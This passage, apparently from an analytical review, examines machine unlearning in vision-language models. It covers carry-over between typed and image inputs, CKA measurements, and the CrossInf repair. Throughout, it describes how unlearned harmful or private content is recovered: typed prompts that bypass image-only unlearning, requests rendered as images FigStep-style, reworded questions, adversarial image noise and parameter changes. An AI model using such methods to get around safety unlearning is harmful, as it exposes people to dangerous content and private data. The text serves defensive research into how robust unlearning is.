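Balaji and colleagues then repeated the image unlearning with the added matrices in different parts of each model. These are the non-refusal scores, in percent:

| Part trained | LLaVA-1.5, JailBreakV | LLaVA-1.5, typed | InstructBLIP, JailBreakV | InstructBLIP, typed | IDEFICS, JailBreakV | IDEFICS, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 73.6 | 90.1 | 95.2 | 76.5 | 100 |
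| Image encoder | 59.9 | 73.6 | 26.9 | 96.1 | 50.8 | 100 |
| Fusion module | 41.3 | 73.6 | 83.3 | 100 | 3.5 | 100 |
| Language model | 0.3 | 44.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Fusion module and language model | 0.1 | 26.4 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 0.0 | 36.1 |

Unlearning that trained only IDEFICS's fusion module blocked most image attacks but not typed prompts. On image attacks, the non-refusal score fell from 76.5% to 3.5% and the classifier score from 28.5% to 6.5%. On typed prompts, the two scores stayed at 100% and 31.9%. The language model's own weights hadn't changed, so an attacker could still get whatever harmful content they held by typing. Testing only with images would have made the unlearning look successful.

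The models' architecture largely explains why the typed scores didn't change. A typed prompt doesn't pass through LLaVA-1.5's image encoder or projector, so training those parts can't affect the response. IDEFICS's cross-attention layers likewise add nothing without an image. InstructBLIP's typed scores changed slightly, perhaps because it received a blank image with each prompt, though Balaji and colleagues don't say.

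They infer that harmful behaviour is located in the language model, and that unlearning doesn't need to change the other parts. The experiment can't establish the first claim, because it would give the same result for any behaviour. If someone trained LLaVA-1.5's projector so that the model described pictures in rhyme, it would still answer typed questions in prose.

For facts about people, *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) found no single place where unlearning takes effect. It compared training only the language weights, only the vision weights, or both during unlearning in three sizes of Qwen3-VL. Training both did not consistently work better than training one. Identity may be a special case, since a model can store a face and a name in different places.

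The results for training the fusion module and language model together are hard to use because the paper's text and table conflict. Balaji and colleagues write that for InstructBLIP, training both gave results identical to training the language model alone. But their table lists 0.4% for the language model alone and 88.5% for both on JailBreakV, and 2.8% and 91.7% on typed prompts. If the table is right, the combined run probably failed, because its scores look much like those from training the fusion module alone.

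### Two runs that should have matched

Training only the language model on images is the same experiment as the reverse test, so Balaji and colleagues ran it twice. LLaVA-1.5 had similar typed non-refusal scores in the two runs (40.3% and 44.4%), as did InstructBLIP (3.1% and 2.8%). IDEFICS scored 31.9% (23 of 72 prompts) in one run and 4.2% (3 of 72) in the other. Both runs used the same prompts, so the choice of prompts can't explain the gap.

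Several of their claims about IDEFICS depend on which run one picks. They say carry-over got worse when the fusion module was also trained, because the score was 36.1%. That is much worse than the 4.2% in one run, but only three prompts worse than the 31.9% in the other. They also report that unlearning halved IDEFICS's accuracy on ordinary questions about photographs, from 23.7% to 11.5%, and suspect that its deeply embedded fusion layers are the cause. That drop occurred in only one run, and in the other, accuracy rose to 28.5%. They count IDEFICS among the models with weak carry-over to typed text in one passage, but say in another that its carry-over is about as strong as InstructBLIP's.

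How unusual is a gap of 28 points? Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, measured the spread in image classifiers. They separated variation from training the original model, $\sigma^2_{train}$, from variation between unlearning runs that start from the same model, $\sigma^2_{unlearn}$:

$$\sigma^2_{overall}=\sigma^2_{train}+\sigma^2_{unlearn}$$

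Results usually varied more between starting models than between unlearning runs. For accuracy on the content to be forgotten, the least stable method had a standard deviation of about 5 points between unlearning runs. Both IDEFICS runs started from the same public model, so only the variation between unlearning runs applies to them.

Other unlearning experiments have varied even less between runs. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy on a test of misleading visual cues varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points over three runs, though that method has a different aim. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated unlearning four times on a small language model, and the runs started close together but diverged as training continued. A thousand steps of gradient ascent might therefore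 produce quite different results from run to run, but an unreported difference in settings is just as plausible an explanation. With one or two runs per condition, differences between the three models may be no larger than differences between runs, at least where IDEFICS is involved.

### Which layers changed the most?

To see where unlearning altered the language model, Balaji and colleagues measured the size of the added matrices. For layer $l$ they compute

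$$\Delta W_l=\|B_lA_l\|_F\cdot\frac{\alpha}{r}$$

and sum this over the adapted matrices in the layer. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so a matrix whose only nonzero entries are 3 and 4 has norm 5.

The largest changes were in layers 24 to 31, the last quarter of the model. Typed and image unlearning also produced similar patterns of change across the layers, with correlations from 0.55 for LLaVA-1.5 to 0.71 for IDEFICS. So if unlearning does carry over better in one direction than the other, the reason probably isn't that the two kinds of training changed different layers.

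A large change in the weights can have less effect than a small one in the right direction. Still, the late position of the large changes is some evidence of what unlearning does. *TULIP* (2026) separates the layers of a language model that form an answer from the later ones that only put it into words. The later layers of a model that never learned a fact can state it equally well when given the internal state of a model that knows it. If harmful answers are mostly complete by layer 24, then much of the unlearning changed how the model expresses an answer rather than how it arrives at one. But the boundary in *TULIP* varies widely between inputs, and nobody has located it in these VLMs.

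### What does a similarity of 1.0 mean?

The other internal measurement, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares what a layer computes before and after unlearning. Give both models the same $n$ inputs and write down the layer's activations, with one row per input, as $X$ for the original model and $Y$ for the unlearned one. After subtracting each column's mean,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

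CKA measures how well a layer preserves the original model's pattern of which inputs are close together and which are far apart. If the layer had only one activation, CKA would be the squared correlation between that activation's old and new values.

Representations can change even when CKA is 1.0, so Balaji and colleagues go too far in writing that 1.0 means they are unchanged. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that CKA stays the same if one rotates all the activations or multiplies them by a constant. CKA also subtracts the means, which hides any shift that all the inputs share.

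They used a debiased version of the formula on 100 inputs of each kind: harmful typed, harmful visual, harmless typed and harmless visual. The correction is sensible because the ordinary formula can inflate scores with so few inputs, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes.

CKA stayed near 1.0 through the early and middle layers and fell sharply in the last ones. The fall was largest for harmful inputs like those used in training, and it began earliest in InstructBLIP, at about layer 20. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in unlearned image classifiers, where the early layers stayed stable and the late ones changed.

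In five of the six combinations of model and direction, a lower CKA on the other kind of input went with stronger carry-over. The exception was LLaVA-1.5 after typed unlearning. Its representations of harmful images had a CKA of 0.95, yet its non-refusal score on FigStep fell from 86% to 1%.

CKA is a poor test of whether knowledge is gone. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) tested how well 20 measures distinguished language models that had learned a set of invented facts from models that hadn't. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, CKA scored 0.648 and the best measure 0.971. When they also took stability into account, CKA came last. They compared each model with one that had never seen the facts, whereas Balaji and colleagues compared theirs with the original model. In both comparisons, the arrangement of a model's activations can change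 without its knowledge changing, and vice versa.

### Did the boundary move, or the images?

Balaji and colleagues attribute the exception to a decision boundary near LLaVA-1.5's output. Under this interpretation, unlearning shifted the boundary between answering and refusing but left the image representations unchanged. The same boundary applies to typed and rendered requests.

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose a model scores every request by how much it resembles a question about Aunt Rosa's plum cake, and refuses when the score is above a threshold. Unlearning lowers the threshold from 9 to 6.

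| Request | Score | Threshold 9, before | Threshold 6, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, typed | 8 | Answers | Refuses |
| The question as a heading in an image | 7 | Answers | Refuses |
| An image of a scene from a novel in which a baker explains the cake | 4 | Answers | Answers |

None of the scores have changed, so CKA is exactly 1, but two of the three responses are different. The recipe is still intact, and a request that looks different enough still retrieves it. This is consistent with the results for FigStep and the varied images.

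The opposite explanation fits just as well. Suppose the threshold stays at 9 and unlearning adds 3 to every score. The scores become 11, 10 and 7, the model gives the same three responses, and CKA is still 1 because every score shifted by the same amount. CKA falls only if the scores change relative to one another. For instance, it would drop to almost zero if the second and third requests swapped scores. FigStep's images look alike, so unlearning could easily have pushed them all in the same direction.

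Unlearning must have changed some activations inside LLaVA-1.5. Balaji and colleagues place the added matrices in the language model's attention layers, so the final step, which converts the last layer's activations into word probabilities, stayed frozen. The model's output can change only if those activations do. A CKA of 0.95 therefore suggests that the change was small compared with the differences between images, that it was much the same for all images, or that it occurred in places the measurement left out. Balaji and colleagues don't say which positions in the prompt they compared.

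They also report no CKA for the varied images, which got past the unlearning. Even that number might not settle the question, since it could be high under either explanation. A more useful measurement would be the direction in which the average activation moves. One could find the direction that separates refused from answered typed requests, and check how far unlearning moves the activations for FigStep images and varied images along it. If it moves both equally but the varied ones started further from refusal, a shared boundary is a good description. If it hardly moves the varied ones, they don't trigger the correction the model learned from typed text.

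Neither measurement would show whether the content survives, because testing that requires intervening on the model. Lee and colleagues copy the unlearned model's activations, layer by layer, into the original model and see whether the original model can still produce the fact. *TULIP* objects to this kind of test because the original model knows the fact and may supply it from its own later layers. Lee and colleagues' procedure checks for this by first copying in activations from a model that never learned the fact, and counting only the layers where that makes the answer worse.

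Their score runs from 0, when the knowledge is fully intact, to 1, when it is as absent as in a model that never learned it. A language model trained to reply "I don't know" scored 0.076 over 361 questions. It scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions, but below 0.05 on names, titles and descriptions. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier also largely restored a model's forgotten answers by putting back its activations from before unlearning. These models were text-only. We would learn far more about LLaVA-1.5 by running the same test with questions rendered as images than we do from CKA.

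### When do rendered words become words?

A boundary in the model's later layers could cover both typed requests and requests shown as images only if the model represents the two alike by that point. They are far apart when they enter the language model. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that, for most image patches, the cosine similarity between the patch's vector and its closest word embedding was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction. At the output, the same positions often produced words that matched the patch.

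*VLMs Read Aloud* (Shi, 2026) examined how Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, reads text rendered as an image. Shi cut the attention from the question and answer to the relevant passage, one stretch of layers at a time, to see when the model takes information from the passage. It did so in layers 12 to 28 for typed passages and in layers 14 to 30 for rendered ones. Shi also applied the model's final output step to its intermediate activations (the logit lens) to see when the rendered words became recognisable. The words appeared only from layer 24 and reached half their peak at layer 30. By then the model had already drawn 81% of what it would take from the image for its answer.

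The logit lens can fail to detect a word until after the layer where it first appears. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a fact appeared 80% erased under the logit lens but only 21% erased when measured by copying activations, because unlearning had changed the form in which the model stored it. Rendered words may also be present in earlier layers in a form that the output step can't decode. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) argues that pictures and words align much earlier. It describes images generated to match a concept's representation in text, many of which were recognisable when matched at the first layer, though they showed things rather than writing.

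Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, found that the image encoder, too, strongly links a written word to the thing it names only in its deepest layers, after it can already recognise text and objects separately. For the language model, rendered words still seem closer to typed ones than photographs are. In *TokenSwap* (2026), replacing words in a question with pictures of the things they name reduced accuracy considerably, but replacing them with pictures of the words themselves reduced it much less.

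If LLaVA-1.5 works roughly like Qwen3-VL-8B, unlearning made its largest changes in the layers where rendered words start to resemble typed ones. That would explain how a correction trained on typed text could stop a FigStep request. It would also mean that the model had processed most of the request before those layers. The comparison is loose, since the two models differ in age, depth and training.

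When the letters were 15 pixels high, Qwen3-VL-8B could transcribe the relevant text for 84% of Shi's questions. On those questions, it answered 55.7% correctly from the image and 66.4% from its own transcript. This is consistent with the idea that typed unlearning carries over better when the model first writes out the request.

### Does the fusion module decide how far unlearning reaches?

Balaji and colleagues think InstructBLIP's 32 query vectors tie images closely to text, so unlearning from images also affects typed requests. In their account, IDEFICS also ties the two together but spreads the connection over many layers, which weakens the effect, while LLaVA-1.5's projector lets the language model handle images and typed text separately.

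Evidence on representations suggests the opposite for two of the designs. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) compared models that put image vectors in the prompt, as LLaVA-1.5 does, with models that feed image features into the layers, as IDEFICS does. Image and text representations gradually merged in the first kind but stayed apart at every depth in the second. Similarity between the two is hard to interpret, because *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that standard scores barely changed in 13 models when noise replaced the image content. Still, the comparison suggests that images and text are more likely to come together in LLaVA-1.5 than in IDEFICS.

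The size of the weight changes doesn't support the account either. When Balaji and colleagues trained only the fusion module, its weights changed by a total of 13 in LLaVA-1.5, 60 in InstructBLIP and 162 in IDEFICS. They use these differences to explain how well such training works, since a larger module can absorb more of the unlearning. But the non-refusal score on JailBreakV fell by 36%, 7% and 95% respectively, so the training had the smallest effect in InstructBLIP, which has the middle-sized module.

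A simpler explanation is that typed text makes up a different share of each model's training input. If a JailBreakV prompt has 100 typed tokens, they make up 76% of what the language model receives in InstructBLIP, where the image adds only 32 vectors, but 15% in LLaVA-1.5, where it adds 576. Unlearning "from images" in InstructBLIP may therefore have been mostly unlearning from typed text, which would explain why it worked on typed prompts. IDEFICS puts no image patches in the prompt, so unlearning should work on typed prompts there too, as it did in one of two runs. Attaching each kind of fusion module to the same language model, and repeating the unlearning several times with each, would distinguish between these explanations.

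## Do other tests also find that unlearned knowledge remains?

Most other tests of unlearned VLMs use photographs instead of rendered text. They check for the same fact in two ways, once with a name typed out and once with a picture of the person or thing. A model that fails one version but reliably answers the other still has the fact. In several of these tests, facts survived unlearning, although some of the widest gaps between results on the two versions come partly from models that had stopped giving usable answers to one kind of question.

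### Cutting a link or removing a fact

Suppose a VLM recognises Aunt Rosa's plum cake in a photograph and knows the recipe. After unlearning, it could fail in three ways:

| Photograph of the cake | Name typed | The recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Answers | Still there, but the picture no longer leads to it |
| Answers | Fails | Still there, but the name no longer leads to it |
| Fails | Fails | Gone, or blocked on both routes |

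Whether the first result counts as a failure depends on the aim. In *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) aim to cut only the link between a person's photograph and her biography. They argue that the biography may be legitimately available in text, but that the photograph should no longer retrieve it. Cutting this link isn't enough to protect a private home address, because anyone who knows the person's name can still ask for it. It also doesn't block lock-picking instructions, because nobody needs a picture to request them.

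In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5-13B after unlearning by gradient ascent. Accuracy on questions that came with a portrait fell from 78.0% to 9.6%, but accuracy on text-only questions about the same people fell only from 76.8% to 35.2%. The researchers suspect that such unlearning may merely "break the alignment between image and knowledge".

One of their comparisons supports this. In the first run, they trained both the projector and the language model. When they trained only the language model, the gap shrank, with 24.8% on questions with a portrait and 33.2% on typed ones. Only images pass through the projector, so training it can make answers about portraits worse without changing the knowledge in the language model.

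The same results also show that unlearning damaged the model's knowledge of people it was supposed to remember. Accuracy for them fell from 70.0% to 14.8% with a portrait and from 76.8% to 29.2% with typed text. The model kept only 38% of its typed-text accuracy for these people, compared with 46% for the people it was supposed to forget, so unlearning did not selectively reduce typed-text accuracy for the people it was meant to target.

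The questions were also multiple choice. If they had four options, guessing would give 25%, so a model scoring 9.6% must often have failed to pick a valid option. The typed score of 35.2% would be only about 10 points better than guessing. Subtracting 25 points from the scores before and after unlearning would lower the surviving share from 46% to about 20%.

### A model that still knows the name

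Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, offer a cleaner case. Their benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that the models already knew, and it tests them on pictures and questions that the unlearning didn't use. One of the nine methods they compared is RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations on forgotten examples towards a random vector. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, in percent:

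| Question | Before | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice, with a picture | 88.82 | 2.48 |
| Single choice, typed | 86.32 | 83.91 |
| Fill in the blank, with a picture | 82.61 | 1.66 |
| Fill in the blank, typed | 78.37 | 76.88 |

The damage here was selective, as accuracy on single-choice questions about things the model should remember fell by about two points with a picture and stayed the same in text. RMU left almost all the facts in place, and anyone could get them by typing the name.

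Chew and colleagues conclude that the model no longer recognises the things in the pictures. That may be true, but a model that had to guess would score as low as 2.48% only if each question had about 40 options. More likely, the pictures disrupted the model's output so badly that it seldom gave a usable answer, in which case it might still have recognised what they showed.

They sort the nine methods by how much each lowered the two kinds of score. RMU and two others mainly cut the link, five lowered both scores, and one was inconsistent. The method of Yao and colleagues, which is the most similar to the loss that Balaji and colleagues used on harmful requests, is one of the five. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it lowered scores on things the model was meant to forget by 34% with pictures and 32% in text. By the same calculation, it lowered scores on things the model should remember almost as much, by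 33% and 28%.

Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set did best overall, and Chew and colleagues say that it removes whole concepts. LLaVA-1.5-7B trained this way scored 0.00% on all three kinds of typed question about forgotten things, including free answers scored by how many words they shared with the true answer. A wrong guess would usually share a word or two, so the model was probably writing nothing or nonsense. It still answered typed questions about the retained things well, so it must have been able to tell the two groups of names apart. This zero therefore shows that the model suppresses its answers, but doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

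Training the model to say "I don't know" gave the clearest evidence that facts survive unlearning. It lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score for free typed answers from 59.49 to 13.73, but the model still picked the correct answer to typed single-choice questions about as often as before (86.32% before, 86.38% after).

Training settings affect the results a lot, so these labels may not hold for the methods in general. RMU clearly beat a method with a KL penalty at one learning rate, but the KL method did better when the rate was five times as high.

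### Invented people may be easier to forget

The test of rendered questions about 50 people used invented profiles that the model had learned shortly before. The comparison of portraits and typed questions by Kawakami and colleagues seems to have used such profiles too. Their percentages are all multiples of 0.4, which fits five questions for each of 50 invented people but not for each of their 20 celebrities. Harmful knowledge, by contrast, mostly comes from a model's original training.

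Facts added by fine-tuning seem easier to remove than facts from the original training. When Chew and colleagues used negative preference optimisation with the same settings on both, recall of the fine-tuned facts collapsed within the first pass through the data, while recall of the original facts faded much more slowly. Kawakami and colleagues could make LLaVA-1.5-13B forget celebrities only with a loss of over 90% of its original performance on MMBench, compared with at most about 10% for invented people.

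Chew and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. To undo fine-tuning, one can always return to the weights from before it, at no cost to anything else. Facts from the original training offer no such way back. Let $\gamma$ be how far the score on the unwanted facts has to fall, and $K$ the most that this score can change per unit of change in the weights. The weights must then move a distance of at least $\gamma/K$. If moving them a distance $d$ costs at least $\mu d^2/2-\varepsilon_0 d$ in other knowledge, the total cost is at least

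$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

Here $\mu$ measures how steeply the damage grows, and $\varepsilon_0$ measures how much a small change could still improve the other knowledge. The bound is positive only when $\varepsilon_0$ is small enough.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about damage, which Chew and colleagues call a strong one. The requirement that $\varepsilon_0$ be small also fits their results poorly. After "I don't know" training, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions with pictures of retained things rose from 40.38% to 87.80%, so the original model had plenty of room to improve. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, and they suggest that tests on invented people make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for harmful content.

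### Which direction carries over better?

In the tests so far, the forget set could include typed questions as well as pictures, so the results don't show how far the effect of one kind of training reaches the other. Liu and colleagues, whose typed unlearning carried over poorly to photographs, also ran the reverse experiment. They used the same 250 entities and kept the test photographs separate from those used in training. With negative preference optimisation, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on forgotten facts was, in percent:

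| Unlearning with | Typed questions | Questions with a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 | 82.6 |
| Typed text | 49.8 | 71.0 |
| Photographs | 62.9 | 45.2 |

Each kind of training worked best on its own kind of question. To measure how much is lost in crossing over, one can subtract the relative fall on the other kind of question from the fall on the kind used in training:

$$\left(1-\frac{49.8}{85.1}\right)-\left(1-\frac{71.0}{82.6}\right)=27\%\quad\text{for typed text,}$$

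$$\left(1-\frac{45.2}{82.6}\right)-\left(1-\frac{62.9}{85.1}\right)=19\%\quad\text{for photographs.}$$

Unlearning with images carries over to typed questions better than typed unlearning carries over to questions with images, though a good deal of the effect is lost either way. Across four methods, each run with LoRA and with full training, the shortfall averaged 21.2 points for typed unlearning and 12.2 for unlearning with photographs. It was smaller for photographs in all eight comparisons, and in all four with a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B.

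Liu and colleagues found that unlearning with photographs carried over to typed questions more than typed unlearning carried over to photographs. This counts against the idea that a VLM first turns a face into a name and then looks up the fact under that name. If it did, typed unlearning would have to act on the lookup, which typed questions and photographs both use, so it should carry over to photographs almost in full. Unlearning with photographs could affect only the step from face to name and leave typed answers unchanged. Perhaps typed unlearning mostly taught the model to react to the tokens of the name, which a photograph doesn't supply, and left much of the fact itself in place.

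### Why harmful requests seemed to go the other way

For harmful requests, Balaji and colleagues had concluded that unlearning with typed text carries over better than unlearning with images. The disagreement could have several causes.

Different starting scores can't be a reason for the difference. For facts, the starting scores are only 2.5 points apart, and the calculation above allows for that. For harmful requests, dividing by the starting score hardly changes the result. LLaVA-1.5 retained 1% of its starting non-refusal score on FigStep after unlearning with typed text, compared with 55% on typed prompts after unlearning with images.

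The use of refusals doesn't explain it either. One of the four methods trains the model to reply with a refusal such as "I don't know", and its shortfall with full training was 26 points for typed text and 16 for photographs, nearly the same pattern as for the other three. A model can learn to refuse harmful requests as a class, which is harder with unrelated facts, and this difference may still matter.

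The kind of image is a more promising explanation. FigStep images contain the words of the request, which a photograph does not. The reverse experiments also differ, because the JailBreakV prompts used for "image" unlearning also contain plenty of harmful typed text.

The comparison by Liu and colleagues is also fairer because it tests the same facts in both forms, while the harmful requests differed in topic and style between the two tests. So the evidence that direction matters is stronger for facts and photographs than for harmful requests, and it doesn't settle the direction for rendered text. Adding a third version of each question to the benchmark, with the entity's name printed in an image in place of the photograph, could test that.

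### Reworded and indirect questions

Rewording a question recovers some facts even when the question is still typed. Liu and colleagues reworded their questions and also wrote two-step questions that build on an unlearned fact, such as which country a singer's birthplace is in. After typed unlearning with negative preference optimisation, Qwen3-VL-8B kept 59% of its score on the direct typed questions, 68% on reworded ones and 76% on two-step ones. The model may be able to guess some two-step answers from a person's career, since people often work in the country where they were born. This doesn't explain the result for reworded questions, which have the same answers as the direct ones.

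*Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (Patil, Sung and colleagues, 2025) tried to recover unlearned facts by changing both questions and pictures, which requires only the ability to query the model. From a LLaVA-1.5-7B trained to forget single facts, changed pictures recovered 32% of the answers, reworded questions 39%, and both together 45.5%. A fact counted as recovered if the answer appeared anywhere among 20 candidates. Twenty guesses at a sport or an animal will sometimes include the right answer by luck, and running the same test on a model that never knew the facts would show how often.

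It is less certain that changing both the picture and the question works better than rewording the question alone. Patil and colleagues report 39% recovery for reworded questions in one set of results but 46.3% in another, for what seems to be the same combination of attack and unlearning method. If the higher figure is right, changing the picture as well added nothing. The best of their six unlearning methods, which removes traces of the answer from the model's internal layers, reduced recovery with both changes to 15.7%. Training the model to give an empty reply left recovery at 78.9%.

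### Recovery with more access

Other attacks need more access than a chat window provides. In *SUA*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the unlearned model's weights to compute faint noise. Adding this noise to portraits brought back some private details about invented people. A weaker version of the attack needs only the probabilities that the model assigns to its output. In *POPS*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to an unlearned model's parameters, which requires permission to retrain the model and, in practice, usually a copy of its weights.

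Their headline figures are hard to compare until one calculates how much of the loss from unlearning each attack reversed:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{after attack}-\text{after unlearning}}{\text{before unlearning}-\text{after unlearning}}$$

| Attack and test | Access needed | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After attack | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image noise, fill in the blank | Weights | 56.00% | 3.67% | 20.67% | 32% |
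| Image noise, fill in the blank | Output probabilities | 56.00% | 3.67% | 7.83% | 8% |
| Parameter changes, multiple choice | Retraining | 43.52% | 40.2% | 42.9% | 81% |
| Parameter changes, fill in the blank | Retraining | 25.73% | 14.51% | 18.2% | 33% |

Unlearning lowered the score in the third row by only 3.3 points, so there was very little to recover, although Li and colleagues describe the result as 82% recovery and nearly complete. The questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Before the attack, the unlearned model still had 82% of its original advantage over guessing. The fill-in-the-blank test is more informative, and there the attack reversed about a third of the loss.

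The image noise also reversed about a third of the loss, a more impressive result because unlearning had removed nearly all the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues computed the noise on 600 questions and tested it on 600 others, so it didn't just encode the test answers. It could still have nudged the model towards common professions or hobbies. Applying the same noise to a model that had never learned the profiles would show how much of the gain comes from this nudge.

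In text-only models, forgotten content can return without anyone targeting it. Several earlier studies cited by Zhang and colleagues found that brief retraining on unrelated data made these models reveal it again, and another reported that unlearning failed after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Both methods require access to the weights, although a service that lets customers fine-tune a model may be enough for retraining. Similarly, Patil and colleagues found that retraining a VLM on unrelated data raised the share of facts they could find in its internal layers from 30.0% to 41.2%.

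### A case where the block held

Some forms of unlearning still work when the question changes. Li and colleagues wanted to cut the link from a picture to a fact in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. These models can also leak the fact in their reasoning, even if they leave it out of the answer. The method finds where the fact first appears in the reasoning and trains the model to continue differently from there. They report that it greatly reduced leaks from the chosen pictures, including when the questions took several different forms.

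This is evidence that rewording a question doesn't always get around a block. The evidence is limited, though, because the method trains on different forms of question together when several are involved. The block held for variations covered in training, which may not include a question printed in the picture. The result also doesn't suggest that the facts were gone, since the models were meant to keep giving them in reply to permitted typed questions, and largely did.

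### The one comparison with words in the image

The results above concern shallow unlearning in general. The pictures used in those tests show people, objects and scenes, and none of the tests examines whether a model that refuses a typed request will answer the same request when its text is shown as an image.

Zhang and colleagues did include such a test, as a point of comparison for their noise. They put the words of the question into the image in the manner of FigStep and counted correct answers to 600 fill-in-the-blank questions about the invented people:

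| Unlearned model | Ordinary question | Reworded, best of six answers | Words in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set | 22 | 28 | 35 |
| LLaVA-1.5, negative preference optimisation | 44 | 52 | 67 |
| Idefics2-8B | 32 | 41 | 55 |

They read the first row as a failed attack, since 35 answers out of 600 is only 5.83%. But putting the words in the image helped on all three models, and it beat rewording each time even though rewording had six chances per question. The rise from 22 to 35 could be luck on its own, but a rise on all three models is harder to attribute to luck. The three results aren't fully independent, though, because the models had all learned the same profiles.

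The raw counts probably understate the effect, because putting questions in images also lowered accuracy for people the model was supposed to remember, from 26.33% to 21.67%, a relative drop of 18%. If the original model's 56% fell by the same proportion, it would be about 46% for questions in images. The first model would then have retained about 13% of its answers to questions in images, against 7% for ordinary ones. The 13% is only a rough estimate, because Zhang and colleagues don't give the original model's score on these images.

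The FigStep result is in the same direction as most of the results for the 50 invented people, where a larger share of answers also survived when questions were shown as images than when they were asked directly. FigStep has a much smaller effect than computed noise, but it requires only the ability to upload a picture to the model. It also rewords the question, so the image may not account for the whole effect.

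## Can unlearning be made to hold for rendered text?

Balaji and colleagues propose a repair called CrossInf, which uses the same data and loss as ordinary unlearning on typed text but trains only selected parts of the language model. After this training, LlamaGuard flagged almost none of the model's responses to the varied images, though many of those responses still weren't refusals. Other possible repairs are to change the training data, change the answers the model learns to give, or check each image before the model sees it.

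### How CrossInf chooses what to train

Many unlearning methods first look for the parts of a model that matter most and then change only those, a pattern Sarwar and colleagues call locate-then-unlearn. CrossInf looks for the parts through which training on one kind of input most affects how the model handles the other.

It compares blocks, where a block is one weight matrix in one layer with LoRA matrices attached, such as the query projection in layer 15. Attaching LoRA to four matrices in each of 32 layers would give 128 blocks.

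For typed unlearning, the calculation starts with 100 typed examples from the forget set and a probe set of 50 examples in image form. For each example and each block, it finds the gradients of the loss with respect to the two LoRA matrices, $A$ and $B$. It keeps only the size of each gradient, so every example is reduced to two numbers per block. The numbers for the typed examples form the rows of a matrix $G_f$, and those for the images form the rows of $G_{cross}$. For block $b$, CrossInf then computes

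$$IF_b=-G_{cross}\,C^{-1}G_f^{\top},\qquad C=\frac{1}{n_f}G_f^{\top}G_f+\lambda I$$

$$S_b=\sum_{i,j}\bigl|IF_b[i,j]\bigr|$$

where $n_f$ is the number of typed examples and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. Each entry of $IF_b$ estimates how strongly training on typed example $j$ would affect image $i$ through that block. The score $S_b$ adds up the entries without their signs. CrossInf keeps the $k$ percent of blocks with the highest scores, freezes the others and runs ordinary unlearning on the typed examples. It never trains on the probe images.

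Suppose there is one typed example and one image, with a single gradient size for each, and $\lambda=1$. If the image's gradient has size $c$ and the typed example's has size $f$, the score is $cf/(f^2+1)$:

| Block | Image gradient, $c$ | Typed gradient, $f$ | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, query projection | 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 3 |
| Layer 15, query projection | 6 | 2 | 2.40 | 1 |
| Layer 28, query projection | 6 | 9 | 0.66 | 2 |

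Keeping the top third would mean training only the block in layer 15. The block in layer 28 has the same image gradient, but it scores lower because its typed gradient is much larger and the formula divides by the square of that gradient. With $\lambda=1{,}000$, layer 28 would come first. Which blocks get trained can therefore depend on $\lambda$, and Balaji and colleagues don't give its value.

The score also ignores direction because it uses only the sizes of the gradients. Comparing the full gradients would show whether suppressing answers to a typed request would also suppress answers to the same request shown as an image. With sizes alone, a block in which training on typed requests would make the model more willing to answer images could rank as high as one in which it would make the model less willing.

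One of the two numbers may also have no effect on the ranking. LoRA training usually starts with $B$ at zero, so that the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. While $B$ is zero, changing $A$ doesn't change the output, so the gradient of $A$ is zero for every example. Balaji and colleagues calculate the scores before training, so if they start $B$ at zero, the ranking depends only on the gradient of $B$.

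### What it costs

Computing the block scores took 75 seconds for LLaVA-1.5, 98 for InstructBLIP and 108 for IDEFICS, or 3.8%, 8.7% and 8.4% of the time that unlearning itself took. Balaji and colleagues call this negligible, and for a single run it is. But nobody knows the right $k$ in advance. They tried 10, 30 and 50, and each value needs its own unlearning run, although the block scores can be reused.

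CrossInf also needs some harmful examples in the other form. Fifty are much easier to collect than 1,500, but Balaji and colleagues don't say where theirs came from. If some were also test images, the blocks would have been chosen using part of the test set.

### Results on the varied images

These are the scores on the varied images after typed unlearning, with the non-refusal score first and the classifier score second, in percent:

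| Training | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|---|
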